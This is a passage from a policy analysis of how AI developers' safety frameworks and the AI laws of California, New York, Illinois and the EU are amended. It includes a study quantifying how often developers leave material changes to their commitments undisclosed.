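- The policy sets out safeguards only for the next level of capability, where it used to look two levels ahead.
- A model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic no longer triggers a duty to make a full case that the company has reduced the risks to acceptable levels.
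- Radiological and nuclear risks disappeared from the policy, as did a reference to cyber operations as a capability under assessment.

Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections it already had, so the rewrite weakened promises about future models and left current safeguards in place.

By 2026, the old pledge was also less firm in the policy's full text than in its opening summary. Version 1.0 allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened this exception considerably. If a rival had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards and would press the US government to act. Zhu points out that the same version replaced the explicit promise to pause with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Anthropic's account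 of the revision did not mention this change.

Version 3.0 also introduced Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months, assess the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally. At least one outside reviewer must examine a report if it covers a model past the AI research threshold and Anthropic has cut information that an outside safety researcher would need. The roadmap lists public, non-binding goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy.

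The Roadmap is much easier to amend than the policy itself. Anthropic may change the goals without board approval, though it says it will try not to lower one merely because it cannot meet it. It keeps a numbered log of changes and an archive of old goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) shows that in February 2026 the company set a goal of building, by January 2027, an internal method for breaking its own safeguards that would match its outside testers. It met the goal in October and removed it from the Roadmap. According to the log, the automated system equalled or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons, so readers can tell that Anthropic removed the goal because it had met it.

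Finally, the new policy contains promises that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model past the AI research threshold, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, it will match their overall level of protection, again delaying if necessary. If a single competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay development.

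### The argument over unilateral promises

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons when it announced version 3.0. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. Second, governments had moved slowly, and the political mood in the United States had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to build the safeguards for more capable models alone. RAND judged that the strongest of its security levels was not currently achievable and would probably require help from the national security community.

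These reasons stem from a collective action problem. The total risk depends on all developers, and if a careful one pauses while the rest continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development. Anthropic argues that it would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models if it paused alone.

Karnofsky also argues that the old policy made honest assessment harder. He expected it to force a long pause once Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, which put enormous pressure on staff to conclude that none had. He felt this pressure himself, though he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions. Rules with severe consequences can distort the measurements that trigger them, especially when the same company writes the rule, runs the test and bears the consequences.

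Critics reply that other people had relied on the promise. In his blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with admitting in advance that it would not keep its word, but thinks it broke promises on which people had based important decisions. He thinks this makes later agreements harder, both among developers and between developers and governments. In a follow-up post, he notes that Anthropic can change the new policy at any time, and concludes that it is a plan of action that depends on trust.

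The history of the pledge fits the commitment problem closely. In 2023, the safeguards for highly capable models were a distant concern and easy to promise. By early 2026, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching such capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights against state-backed thieves by then without a pause or something close to it. The company withdrew the promise when it was about to become hard to keep. It may have done so in good faith, as Kydland and Prescott's theory would predict.

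Karnofsky replies that people should judge a change on its merits, and that a rigid promise does harm if its maker guessed wrong about the future. He does not believe that any leading developer would pause for long because of such a policy. He expects that a company that keeps the promise until it would require a pause will then discard it, and that company frameworks in general will lose credibility. He also considered leaving the old text in place until Anthropic had to invoke its exception. He rejected this partly because the company would have had two incompatible plans in the meantime, and partly because a last-minute change would have sent a worse signal to rivals.

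Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later came to a similar view. They think Anthropic would probably never have paused, so they prefer an open change to a promise the company would not keep. But they still see a loss, because a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and a report in which the company admits high risk while justifying deployment will attract less attention. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without adopting the new reporting.

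The reply is convincing against promises to pause regardless of what rivals do, but less so as a defence of the whole rewrite, because a company can make a promise conditional without making it weak. In the race model by Han and colleagues, a developer's promise of safety takes effect only if its rival makes the same promise, and unsafe behaviour still falls in many cases. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is similar, but it requires strong evidence about every competitor with a comparable model, so one secretive developer can keep it from taking effect. Some promises also do not depend on rivals, and would put Anthropic at little disadvantage even if nobody else made them. Williams and Freund suggest two such promises, a minimum level of staffing for the Roadmap's goals and board approval before Anthropic deploys models above a certain capability.

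Some evidence suggests that a company will act without a binding rule. In late November 2026, CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reported that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on future ones. This somewhat contradicts the critics' expectation that companies would put business plans ahead of safety. But chief executive Dario Amodei announced the waiting period in a blog post. Unless Anthropic adds it to the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company can drop it without a board vote or a changelog entry.

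### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has published two versions of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023 and April 2025. Google DeepMind has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework since May 2024. Both developers have added clauses that take competitors into account, as Zhu documents.

A clause in OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capabilities, the framework's two upper risk categories, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI listed it among the twelve changes in its 2025 changelog. Unlike version 2.0, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, allows the company to consider marginal risk when it decides whether to deploy a model. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what competitors' models already pose.

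These clauses let a developer change what its framework requires in practice without amending the text. Kydland and Prescott's argument is compatible with such rules if they set out beforehand what happens in each case, but these clauses only partly do so. OpenAI's clause describes a trigger, but someone still has to judge whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, and a developer can seldom see all of them. DeepMind's clause does not specify how much weight to give marginal risk.

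The direction of the adjustment also matters. OpenAI's clause starts from a high level of protection and permits a lower one if any rival is careless, while Anthropic's promise to match its competitors starts from a lower level and requires a higher one only if all of them are careful. Suppose there are five relevant rivals, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of being demonstrably careful. The chance that all five are careful is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so the chance that at least one is not is about 67 per cent. With these invented figures, the condition for loosening is twice as likely to hold as the condition for tightening.

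Such clauses could also trigger one another. If a small developer released a powerful model with weak safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own. If that made OpenAI's model more dangerous, a risky DeepMind model would look less harmful by comparison. Every company could comply with its framework while the overall risk rose. Anthropic has a partial check against this. If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in its decision to go ahead, both the board and the trustees must approve the Risk Report, and the report must describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and seek regulation. The trustees therefore have a veto in this one situation, though they lack one over changes to the policy itself.

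Outsiders can also find it hard to learn who within a company makes such decisions. Google DeepMind's framework once named three councils responsible for them, but a later version refers to an "appropriate governance function", which could be almost any group in the company. Another edit changed a statement that the company "will" update its case for a model's safety to one that it "may" do so if it thinks this necessary.

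Microsoft has even relaxed its rules for updating its framework. It had promised to discuss possible improvements every six months, but in February 2026 it changed this to every twelve months. In its changelog, Microsoft mentioned adjusting the "update cadence" to match regulatory obligations, but not that reviews would become less frequent.

### How Zhu measured undisclosed changes

These examples suggest that a developer's own account of a revision can be incomplete. To measure how incomplete, Zhu used every available public version of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven developers had published more than one version. Zhu selected twelve pairs of consecutive versions from those seven and traced 710 commitments through them.

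A commitment here is any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, whether it uses "must", "will" or only "may". For each commitment, Zhu looked for the matching passage in the later version and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed the commitment, or moved it to another document. Zhu counted new commitments as additions. A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the developer discloses, or what consequence follows. Rewording that alters none of these is not material.

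Next, Zhu asked whether someone who had read only the developer's account of the revision would know about each material change. That account could be a changelog, a redline or an announcement. There are three possible answers, which Anthropic's move from version 2.2 to 3.0 illustrates:

- Announced: the account makes clear that this commitment changed and in which direction. Anthropic removed a promise to delete a model's weights in certain circumstances. Its announcement never mentioned deletion, but it explained that Anthropic was replacing hard unilateral commitments with more realistic ones, and Zhu accepted this as enough.
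- Partly announced: the account points to the kind of commitment but does not give the direction or substance of the change. Anthropic used to run a full assessment when a model had grown notably more capable, including when its "effective compute" had increased fourfold. The announcement gave the new schedule for Risk Reports without mentioning that this trigger had gone.
- Silent: the account does not identify the change even in general terms. Anthropic dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards than ASL-2, and the announcement did not mention it.

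The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account fails to identify. Let M be the number of material changes, P the number partly announced and S the number that are silent. Zhu calculates two rates:

strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M

Anthropic made 86 material changes in version 3.0. It announced 28, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as undisclosed, is therefore 67 per cent (58 of 86). The lenient rate, which counts them as disclosed, is 31 per cent (27 of 86). Anthropic's account of this revision ran to more than 14,000 words, so brevity did not cause the gaps.

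### What the study found

Eight of the twelve pairs came with some account of the changes. xAI, the developer of Grok, made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them.

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
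| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 64% | 30% |

Accounts with more separate items seemed to disclose more, although eight pairs are too few to establish this. OpenAI published twelve items for 42 changes and had a strict rate of 57 per cent, while Microsoft published six for 21 changes and had the highest rate. Longer accounts did not reliably disclose more.

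Zhu also found that 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments, or 75 per cent, weakened, removed or relocated them. This figure excludes 173 new commitments, so it does not show that the frameworks became weaker overall. If the new commitments count as strengthening, the developers strengthened or added about 250 commitments and weakened, removed or relocated 230. The counts also don't measure whether a new reporting duty makes up for the removal of a promise to pause. The 75 per cent figure is best read as describing what happens to promises a developer has already made. This still matters because someone who relied on one of those promises gains little from a new one about something else.

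Developers were less clear about changes that weakened their obligations. On the strict measure, 70 per cent of weakenings were undisclosed (130 of 187), against 52 per cent of strengthenings (28 of 54). On the lenient measure, the figures were nearly equal, at 33 and 30 per cent. Developers therefore seem to leave out both kinds of change about equally often, but they tend to describe weakenings more vaguely. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive. Changelog writers may be more enthusiastic about the measures they have added.

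Some amendments have removed numerical criteria, which are the easiest to check. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that accelerates AI research once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The later text refers only to substantial acceleration over historical rates, though the company described the definitions as "sharpened" in its announcement. xAI had promised to deploy a system only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a particular test. In June 2026, it replaced this promise with general criteria for acceptable risk.

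Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced without changing the version number. Most of the edits were trivial, but in March 2025 Meta narrowed the scope of its whole framework while still labeling it "version 1.1". The framework had covered models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones, and the replacement covered only those that exceed them.

### How far to trust the figures

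The main weakness of the study is that no human coded the changes independently of Zhu. Claude models did the first round of coding and later repeated it, and Zhu, who had also written the coding rules, resolved the disagreements. When two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 changes, they agreed closely with Zhu on what was material. They agreed less on what a developer had announced, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Researchers in this field usually require at least 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Claude may also be biased in coding Anthropic's policy because Anthropic makes it, although Anthropic's rates are close to the average.

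After Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 per cent, but the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 per cent because many changes moved from silent to partly announced. The claim that developers leave most changes at least partly unexplained is therefore much more reliable than any estimate of how many they omit altogether.

The strict rate also drops to 49 per cent if Zhu counts whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments, and treats a section as announced when the account identifies any change in it. The finding about weakenings and strengthenings rests on only 54 strengthenings, and four of the eight revisions had fewer than five strengthenings each. The finding holds in seven of the eight revisions, but the standard test behind it treats all the changes as independent, and changes in the same revision probably are not. No comparable figure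 exists for other industries, so it is unclear whether 64 per cent is unusually high.

### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment and say whether the change strengthens or weakens it, in a form that readers can check against the text. Existing rules require less. California requires a justification for material changes and the EU's Code requires a changelog, but a general description can satisfy either requirement.

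The case for the duty follows from the way reputation works. Under the earlier condition, G ≤ δV / (1 − δ), a party keeps its word if the gain from a breach does not exceed the value of its reputation. This assumes that outsiders notice every breach. If they notice only a share q of breaches, the condition becomes

G ≤ qδV / (1 − δ)

In the earlier example, a good reputation was worth 9. If outsiders noticed only the 30 per cent of weakenings that developers clearly announce, that reputation could deter only breaches worth up to 2.7. For important changes, q is surely higher, because journalists and researchers compare the versions, as they did with version 3.0. But a developer's own account may be all that most readers see of the many small changes that nobody else writes about.

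A redline is the easiest way to meet most of the duty, since software can produce one in seconds. Zhu tested this on Anthropic's move from version 3.0 to 3.1, which the company described as mostly clarification. The redline contained 15 edits. Zhu judged that nine of them produced five material changes, four of which weakened a commitment. The redline marked all five, while the two written summaries left two of them unclear or unmentioned. However, a redline does not separate important edits from trivial ones, and neither it nor the summaries stated whether those two changes strengthened or weakened a commitment. Anthropic published no redline for version 3.0, its largest revision, where a reader would have needed one most. A redline with a short list of material changes would work better than either alone.

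The duty to list every weakened commitment could give developers a reason to make fewer commitments, or to word them so loosely that later changes do not count as material. Regulators could limit this by setting minimum content for frameworks. People could also dispute which changes are material, as Zhu's own recoding shows, so it would help to require the redline in every case and let only the list depend on a judgement of materiality.

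Commitments can also move between documents. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations, and it moved commitments about security audits there in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy without saying so. A change to one document can also lead to a change in the other. Sixteen days after version 3.4 of the policy changed the AI research threshold, Anthropic aligned the compliance framework's corresponding threshold with it. The compliance framework has a changelog, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts from the site hosting it, so outsiders cannot check the log against them. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that the compliance framework is weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and contains nothing binding on models that Anthropic uses internally. A duty that covered only one of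 the two documents would miss such changes.

### The four questions for company frameworks

1. Who may propose a change? At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Outsiders can only make suggestions, though readers' comments did lead to version 3.1.
2. Who can block it? Anthropic's board. The trustees must be part of the discussion but cannot stop a change, and neither regulators nor other developers have a say. The frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind are likewise the companies' own documents, which they can revise without outside consent.
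3. How long does it take? There is no minimum. A new version of Anthropic's policy can take effect on the day of publication, and the shortest gap between two versions so far is 27 days.
4. What applies if there is no agreement? The old text stays in force, with the Responsible Scaling Officer interpreting it. Since the only agreement Anthropic needs is its own, this protects outsiders only when the company's leaders disagree among themselves.

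## How California, New York and Illinois provide for updates

Three American states have given legal force to companies' own frameworks while leaving developers free to rewrite them. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the duties in Illinois's Senate Bill 315 start in stages in 2027 and 2028. All three use the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They cover frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

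### Rules that a developer writes and must follow

Under SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework covering ten subjects, including how it sets risk thresholds, protects model weights and will update the framework. The developer therefore writes its own amendment rule. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any "material modification", with a justification, within 30 days of making it.

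Developers do not need California's approval for a change. The state's law also leaves "material modification" undefined, so the developer first decides whether an edit is significant enough to require a public justification. The Attorney General, who alone can sue for penalties, could challenge that decision in court but would have to notice the edit first, and developers describe many of their changes vaguely or not at all.

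Suppose a developer's framework requires six weeks of outside testing before each release, but the developer wants to release a model after two because a rival has just launched one. If it does so without changing the framework, it breaks the law and risks a penalty of up to $1 million. If it first changes the requirement to two weeks, the same release is lawful. The developer must justify the change honestly, because the law bans materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, but the justification does not have to be strong. "Our competitors test for two weeks" would probably be enough. Because developers have 30 days to publish a change, the developer might even be able to release the model before publishing. SB 53 does not settle whether a change takes effect before it is published, so a cautious developer would publish first.

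A developer can therefore be penalised for breaking a promise but not for amending it. The penalty is also small, since $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large. A developer must still cover all ten subjects, but the law sets no minimum level of protection for them.

Anthropic supported SB 53. In a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the company warned that without the law, developers would have growing incentives to "dial back" their safety programmes to compete. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. SB 53 would have allowed this even if the pledge had been in the framework that Anthropic keeps for its legal duties. The law does, however, penalise developers for ignoring promises that are still in their frameworks.

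### Who decides what counts as a frontier model

The California Legislature wrote the definitions in SB 53, and only it can change them. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It has to consider the views of academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies. It should aim for definitions that a developer can apply before it starts training and that outsiders can verify. It must also match any federal definition that fits the law's purposes. The Department reports its recommendations to the Legislature, which does not have to adopt them.

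Earlier drafts of California's SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Lawmakers removed that power in September 2025, less than a month before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill. In 2024 Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, with a message that called adaptability "critical". That bill would have given a similar power to a new Board of Frontier Models, so it was more adaptable on this point than SB 53.

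The committee's analysis supports flexible definitions because more efficient training weakens compute thresholds and compute may stop being the best measure of danger. The experts Newsom convened after his veto had recommended ways to update the numbers and to replace the measures. The Department can recommend either kind of change, including a definition based on what a model can do.

The committee records only that lawmakers removed the Attorney General's power "to address opposition concerns". It quotes a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, but they were objecting to a revenue test, which they thought would miss small companies with powerful models, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek. One plausible objection to the power is that the Attorney General would have decided whom the law covers and then sued them under it. A developer could also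 have planned a training run under one definition and then been covered by a new one. A change by statute gives more warning, and voters can hold legislators responsible for it.

These are fair objections, but lawmakers could have met them by giving the power to another agency and exempting training runs already under way. However, an agency that can update a threshold may not do so. The EU, for example, has not changed its threshold.

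A more practical weakness is that the Department's yearly advice covers only three definitions, while the first serious pressure to update SB 53 concerned other parts of the law. SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. After an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Newsom ordered state officials in September 2026 to convene experts on strengthening the law. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), one task was to extend the definition to loss-of-control incidents like this one.

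The panel of four reported two months later. Its main proposal is for the state to set baseline standards that every developer must follow, where developers now write their own, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). In the earlier example, a state minimum of six weeks' testing would stop the developer from cutting its own figure to two. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the panel also wants developers to report incidents within 48 hours, where SB 53 allows 15 days. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026. Any that pass will probably go to Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra.

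The Department of Technology's first report, a separate document, does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026, a few weeks before the deadline.

### A promise that New York's legislature kept

New York's RAISE Act depended from the start on a promise to amend it. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul wanted something closer to California's law. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In New York, the governor can negotiate changes with the legislature when signing a bill, and the legislature then passes them as a "chapter amendment", as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains.

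New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, although neither she nor lawmakers intended the text she signed to govern developers. The signed text identified large developers by their spending on compute, but lawmakers had committed to replacing this with a test of $500 million in revenue, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. It also banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended law drops this ban and lowers the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

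Hochul took a risk by signing the original act, because the legislature could then have kept the stricter text it had already voted for, but it passed the amendment as promised. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, the second chamber passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. It repealed the original rules and replaced them completely. The original act was to take effect on 19 March, the ninetieth day after it became law, so the stricter text seems to have been in force for eight days.

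The legislature's promise was not legally binding, but the legislature probably kept it to protect its reputation. A governor and a legislature bargain over bills and budgets every year, so a legislature that broke such a deal could expect more vetoes. The promise was also unusually easy to keep, because the two sides had already settled the main terms and announced them publicly, and their interests had little time to change in the 98 days between the two signatures. A promise about how to regulate models that nobody has built yet has neither advantage.

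### What New York's new office may change

New York's amended act creates an office, now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), in the state's Department of Financial Services. DIGIT may adopt rules "to implement" the act as needed (New York State Assembly, 2026). It may also consider new reporting and publication requirements, for example about what a developer learned after an incident. SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable power.

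Davis Wright Tremaine calls the New York office's rulemaking authority broad, but it does not expressly extend to definitions. The statute itself sets the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. From January 2028 the office must publish a yearly report with any updates it recommends, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. The office can therefore add to what developers must disclose, but, like California's Department of Technology, it can only advise on which developers the law covers.

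California and New York both require large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer chooses the other schedule and informs the state, while New York's extra authority means the office has to agree to it. Guidance from the Department of Financial Services now sets quarterly deadlines, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

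The office could also affect company frameworks through interpretation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks required by the two states as identical, but New York, unlike California, requires developers to describe their practices "in detail". A rule on how much detail is enough could make the standard stricter without a new statute. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help the office review frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), but the act does not give the office power to reject one. New York also copied California's 30-day rule for material modifications, and its developers can lower their own standards in the same way.

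New York is still setting up these arrangements. In September 2026 the office hired its first full-time employee, a deputy director for the RAISE Act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. By the end of November developers could register through an online portal, but the office does not appear to have published any draft regulations.

Lawmakers have proposed a bill, RAISE Act 2.0, without waiting for the office's recommendations. It would extend the law to any developer that has spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years. It would also require yearly outside audits and charge fines by the day, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. The current act provides no clear way to widen its coverage other than new legislation.

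### Outside audits in Illinois

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state from 1 January 2027, and must publish a framework and hire an auditor from 1 January 2028.

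Each year the auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied with the act's framework and transparency rules, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor can see unredacted documents. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the audit's result. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

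These audits should make unannounced changes to a framework riskier for developers. Illinois has the same rule on material modifications as the other two states, and auditors check compliance with it, among other things. Someone outside the company will therefore have to consider whether an unannounced edit was material. The auditor doesn't assess whether the new text is safe enough, so a developer that openly lowers its standard and then follows it should pass.

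Much will depend on how independent the auditors are, since the developer chooses and pays them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio. California's panel suggested that state officials might assign auditors to companies. An early draft of SB 53 also included audits starting in 2030, but lawmakers dropped them along with the Attorney General's rulemaking power. The panel now wants to make independent testing compulsory.

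The Illinois act has no general rulemaking clause like New York's. The state's emergency management agency must recommend any updates to the legislature by 1 January 2029, a year later than in New York and two years later than in California, and every year after that.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| First recommendations due | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |
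| What they may cover | Three definitions | The whole act | The whole act |
| Who changes the definitions | Legislature | Legislature | Legislature |
| Agency may add reporting duties | No | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Normal deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Duties a federal rule can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole act |

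### When a federal rule can stand in for a state one

All three laws let a developer follow a federal rule in place of certain state duties. In California this works in four steps:

1. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, may adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The document's standards for reporting incidents must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk.
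2. A developer declares to the Office that it intends to follow the designated document.
3. As long as it meets the federal standard, it counts as complying with California's incident-reporting rules. If it fails to meet it, it violates California law, even if the federal document is only voluntary guidance.
4. The arrangement ends when the developer withdraws its declaration or the Office revokes the designation. The Office must revoke it if the federal document stops meeting the conditions.

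Designation spares developers from reporting the same incident under two sets of rules, but it also gives a federal agency some influence over what California requires. Suppose federal guidance sets a 10-day reporting deadline, California designates it, and the federal agency later extends the deadline to 30 days. The Office would have to revoke the designation, because a 30-day deadline is much weaker than California's 15-day one, but SB 53 doesn't say how soon. Until the Office acted, developers could follow the weaker version. The Office could prevent this by naming a dated version of the guidance in its regulation, but it would then have to adopt a new regulation for every harmless federal revision.

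New York's procedure is nearly the same, except that developers must also send the state copies of their federal reports. Illinois goes further and treats a developer that follows a designated federal rule as complying with the whole act. It also sets a stricter condition, because the federal rule must require outside audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The Illinois agency designates the rule on its website, without a formal regulation.

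California's wording is clear about how the arrangement ends, but the Illinois text is less so. In Illinois, a developer's protection lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration. If the federal rule no longer qualifies, the agency must issue "updated guidance documents", but the act does not say that the protection then ends. A court would probably find that it does, because only a designated rule can protect a developer.

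No state has an obvious federal rule to designate yet. Newsom's office noted in September 2026 that no federal law required AI companies to report dangerous incidents. The procedure also assumes that states keep their own rules, but bills in Congress would override those rules if passed.

### Raising the threshold to 10^27

To see how these procedures work in practice, suppose most experts come to agree that the threshold should be raised from 10^26 operations to 10^27 because ordinary models now exceed the lower figure.

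In California, the Department of Technology could recommend the new figure in its January 2027 report. A legislator would then have to introduce a bill, which both chambers would have to pass and the governor sign. SB 53 took almost nine months, from 7 January to 29 September 2025, and came into force the following January. On the same timetable, the threshold would rise in January 2028. A legislator could also introduce the bill without waiting for the Department's report, which is only advisory.

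In New York, the office's first recommendations are due in January 2028, although legislators can again act sooner. Enacting a change can be quick if the governor and legislative leaders have already agreed on it. The chapter amendment took 80 days from introduction to signature. Without such agreement, the process can take much longer. The governor's decision on the original RAISE Act alone took about six months.

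New York's office probably cannot raise the compute threshold, because a rule that contradicts the statute would not implement it. But the office might be able to affect which models exceed the threshold. The statute counts compute used for the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material modifications, but does not mention compute used to generate synthetic training data. A developer might use 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and 3 × 10^25 to generate synthetic data for it. If both count, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered. If the office adopted a rule excluding the compute used for synthetic data, the model would fall below the threshold. California's law has the same gap, but no agency there has express power to fill it, so a court or the Legislature would have to resolve the question.

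Relaxing only one state's law would also do little for most developers. If California alone moved to 10^27, a large developer with a model at 3 × 10^26 would no longer owe reports to California, but it would still need a framework for New York. But a single state that lowered its threshold could impose duties on developers that the other two exempt. Those developers could avoid the duties by staying out of that state, but this would be expensive. Dougherty (2026) reports that legislators estimate the three states make up about 40 per cent of the US AI market. The shared template therefore makes the rules easier to tighten than to relax, at least for developers that operate in all three states.

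### The four questions for the state laws

1. Who may propose a change? Only the developer can propose a change to its framework. Any legislator can propose a change to the statute, and a state agency must give yearly advice.
2. Who can block it? Nobody outside the company can block a change to its framework. Either chamber of the legislature can stop a change to the statute by not passing it, and the governor can veto it. New York's office can add reporting duties without the legislature's consent.
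3. How long does it take? A developer can change its framework at once and has 30 days to publish and justify a material modification. Statutory changes have taken from 80 days, for New York's amendment agreed in advance, to almost nine months for SB 53.
4. What applies if there is no agreement? The old statute stays in force, including the 10^26 threshold. A framework needs no agreement, so the developer's new text applies even if the state objects.

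## How the text of the EU Code of Practice can be changed

The American state laws combine statutes with company frameworks. The EU's Code falls between a statute and a company framework, and is amended differently from either. Officials can organise a new version, but it applies only to developers that sign it.

### From Article 56 to a signed code

Article 55 of the AI Act briefly states the extra duties for the riskiest models, and Article 56 leaves the detail to codes of practice, which the AI Office must encourage and facilitate. The Office may invite developers and national authorities to help draw up the codes. Civil society groups, academics and others may support the process.

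The Act does not specify who writes the text. The AI Office chose independent experts with no financial interests in the matter to chair four working groups. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), there were 13 of these experts, and more than 1,000 stakeholders contributed. The Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports 427 submissions to the opening consultation, and 354 and 336 responses to surveys on the first two drafts. Developers also had their own workshops with the chairs. The drafters missed Article 56's deadline of 2 May 2025 by more than two months.

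Once the Code was finished, Article 56 required the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, to assess whether it covered the Act's duties. The Commission concluded on 1 August 2025 that it did, one day before those duties began to apply, and the Board agreed. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, notes that the Commission left the Code open to later monitoring, evaluation and adaptation.

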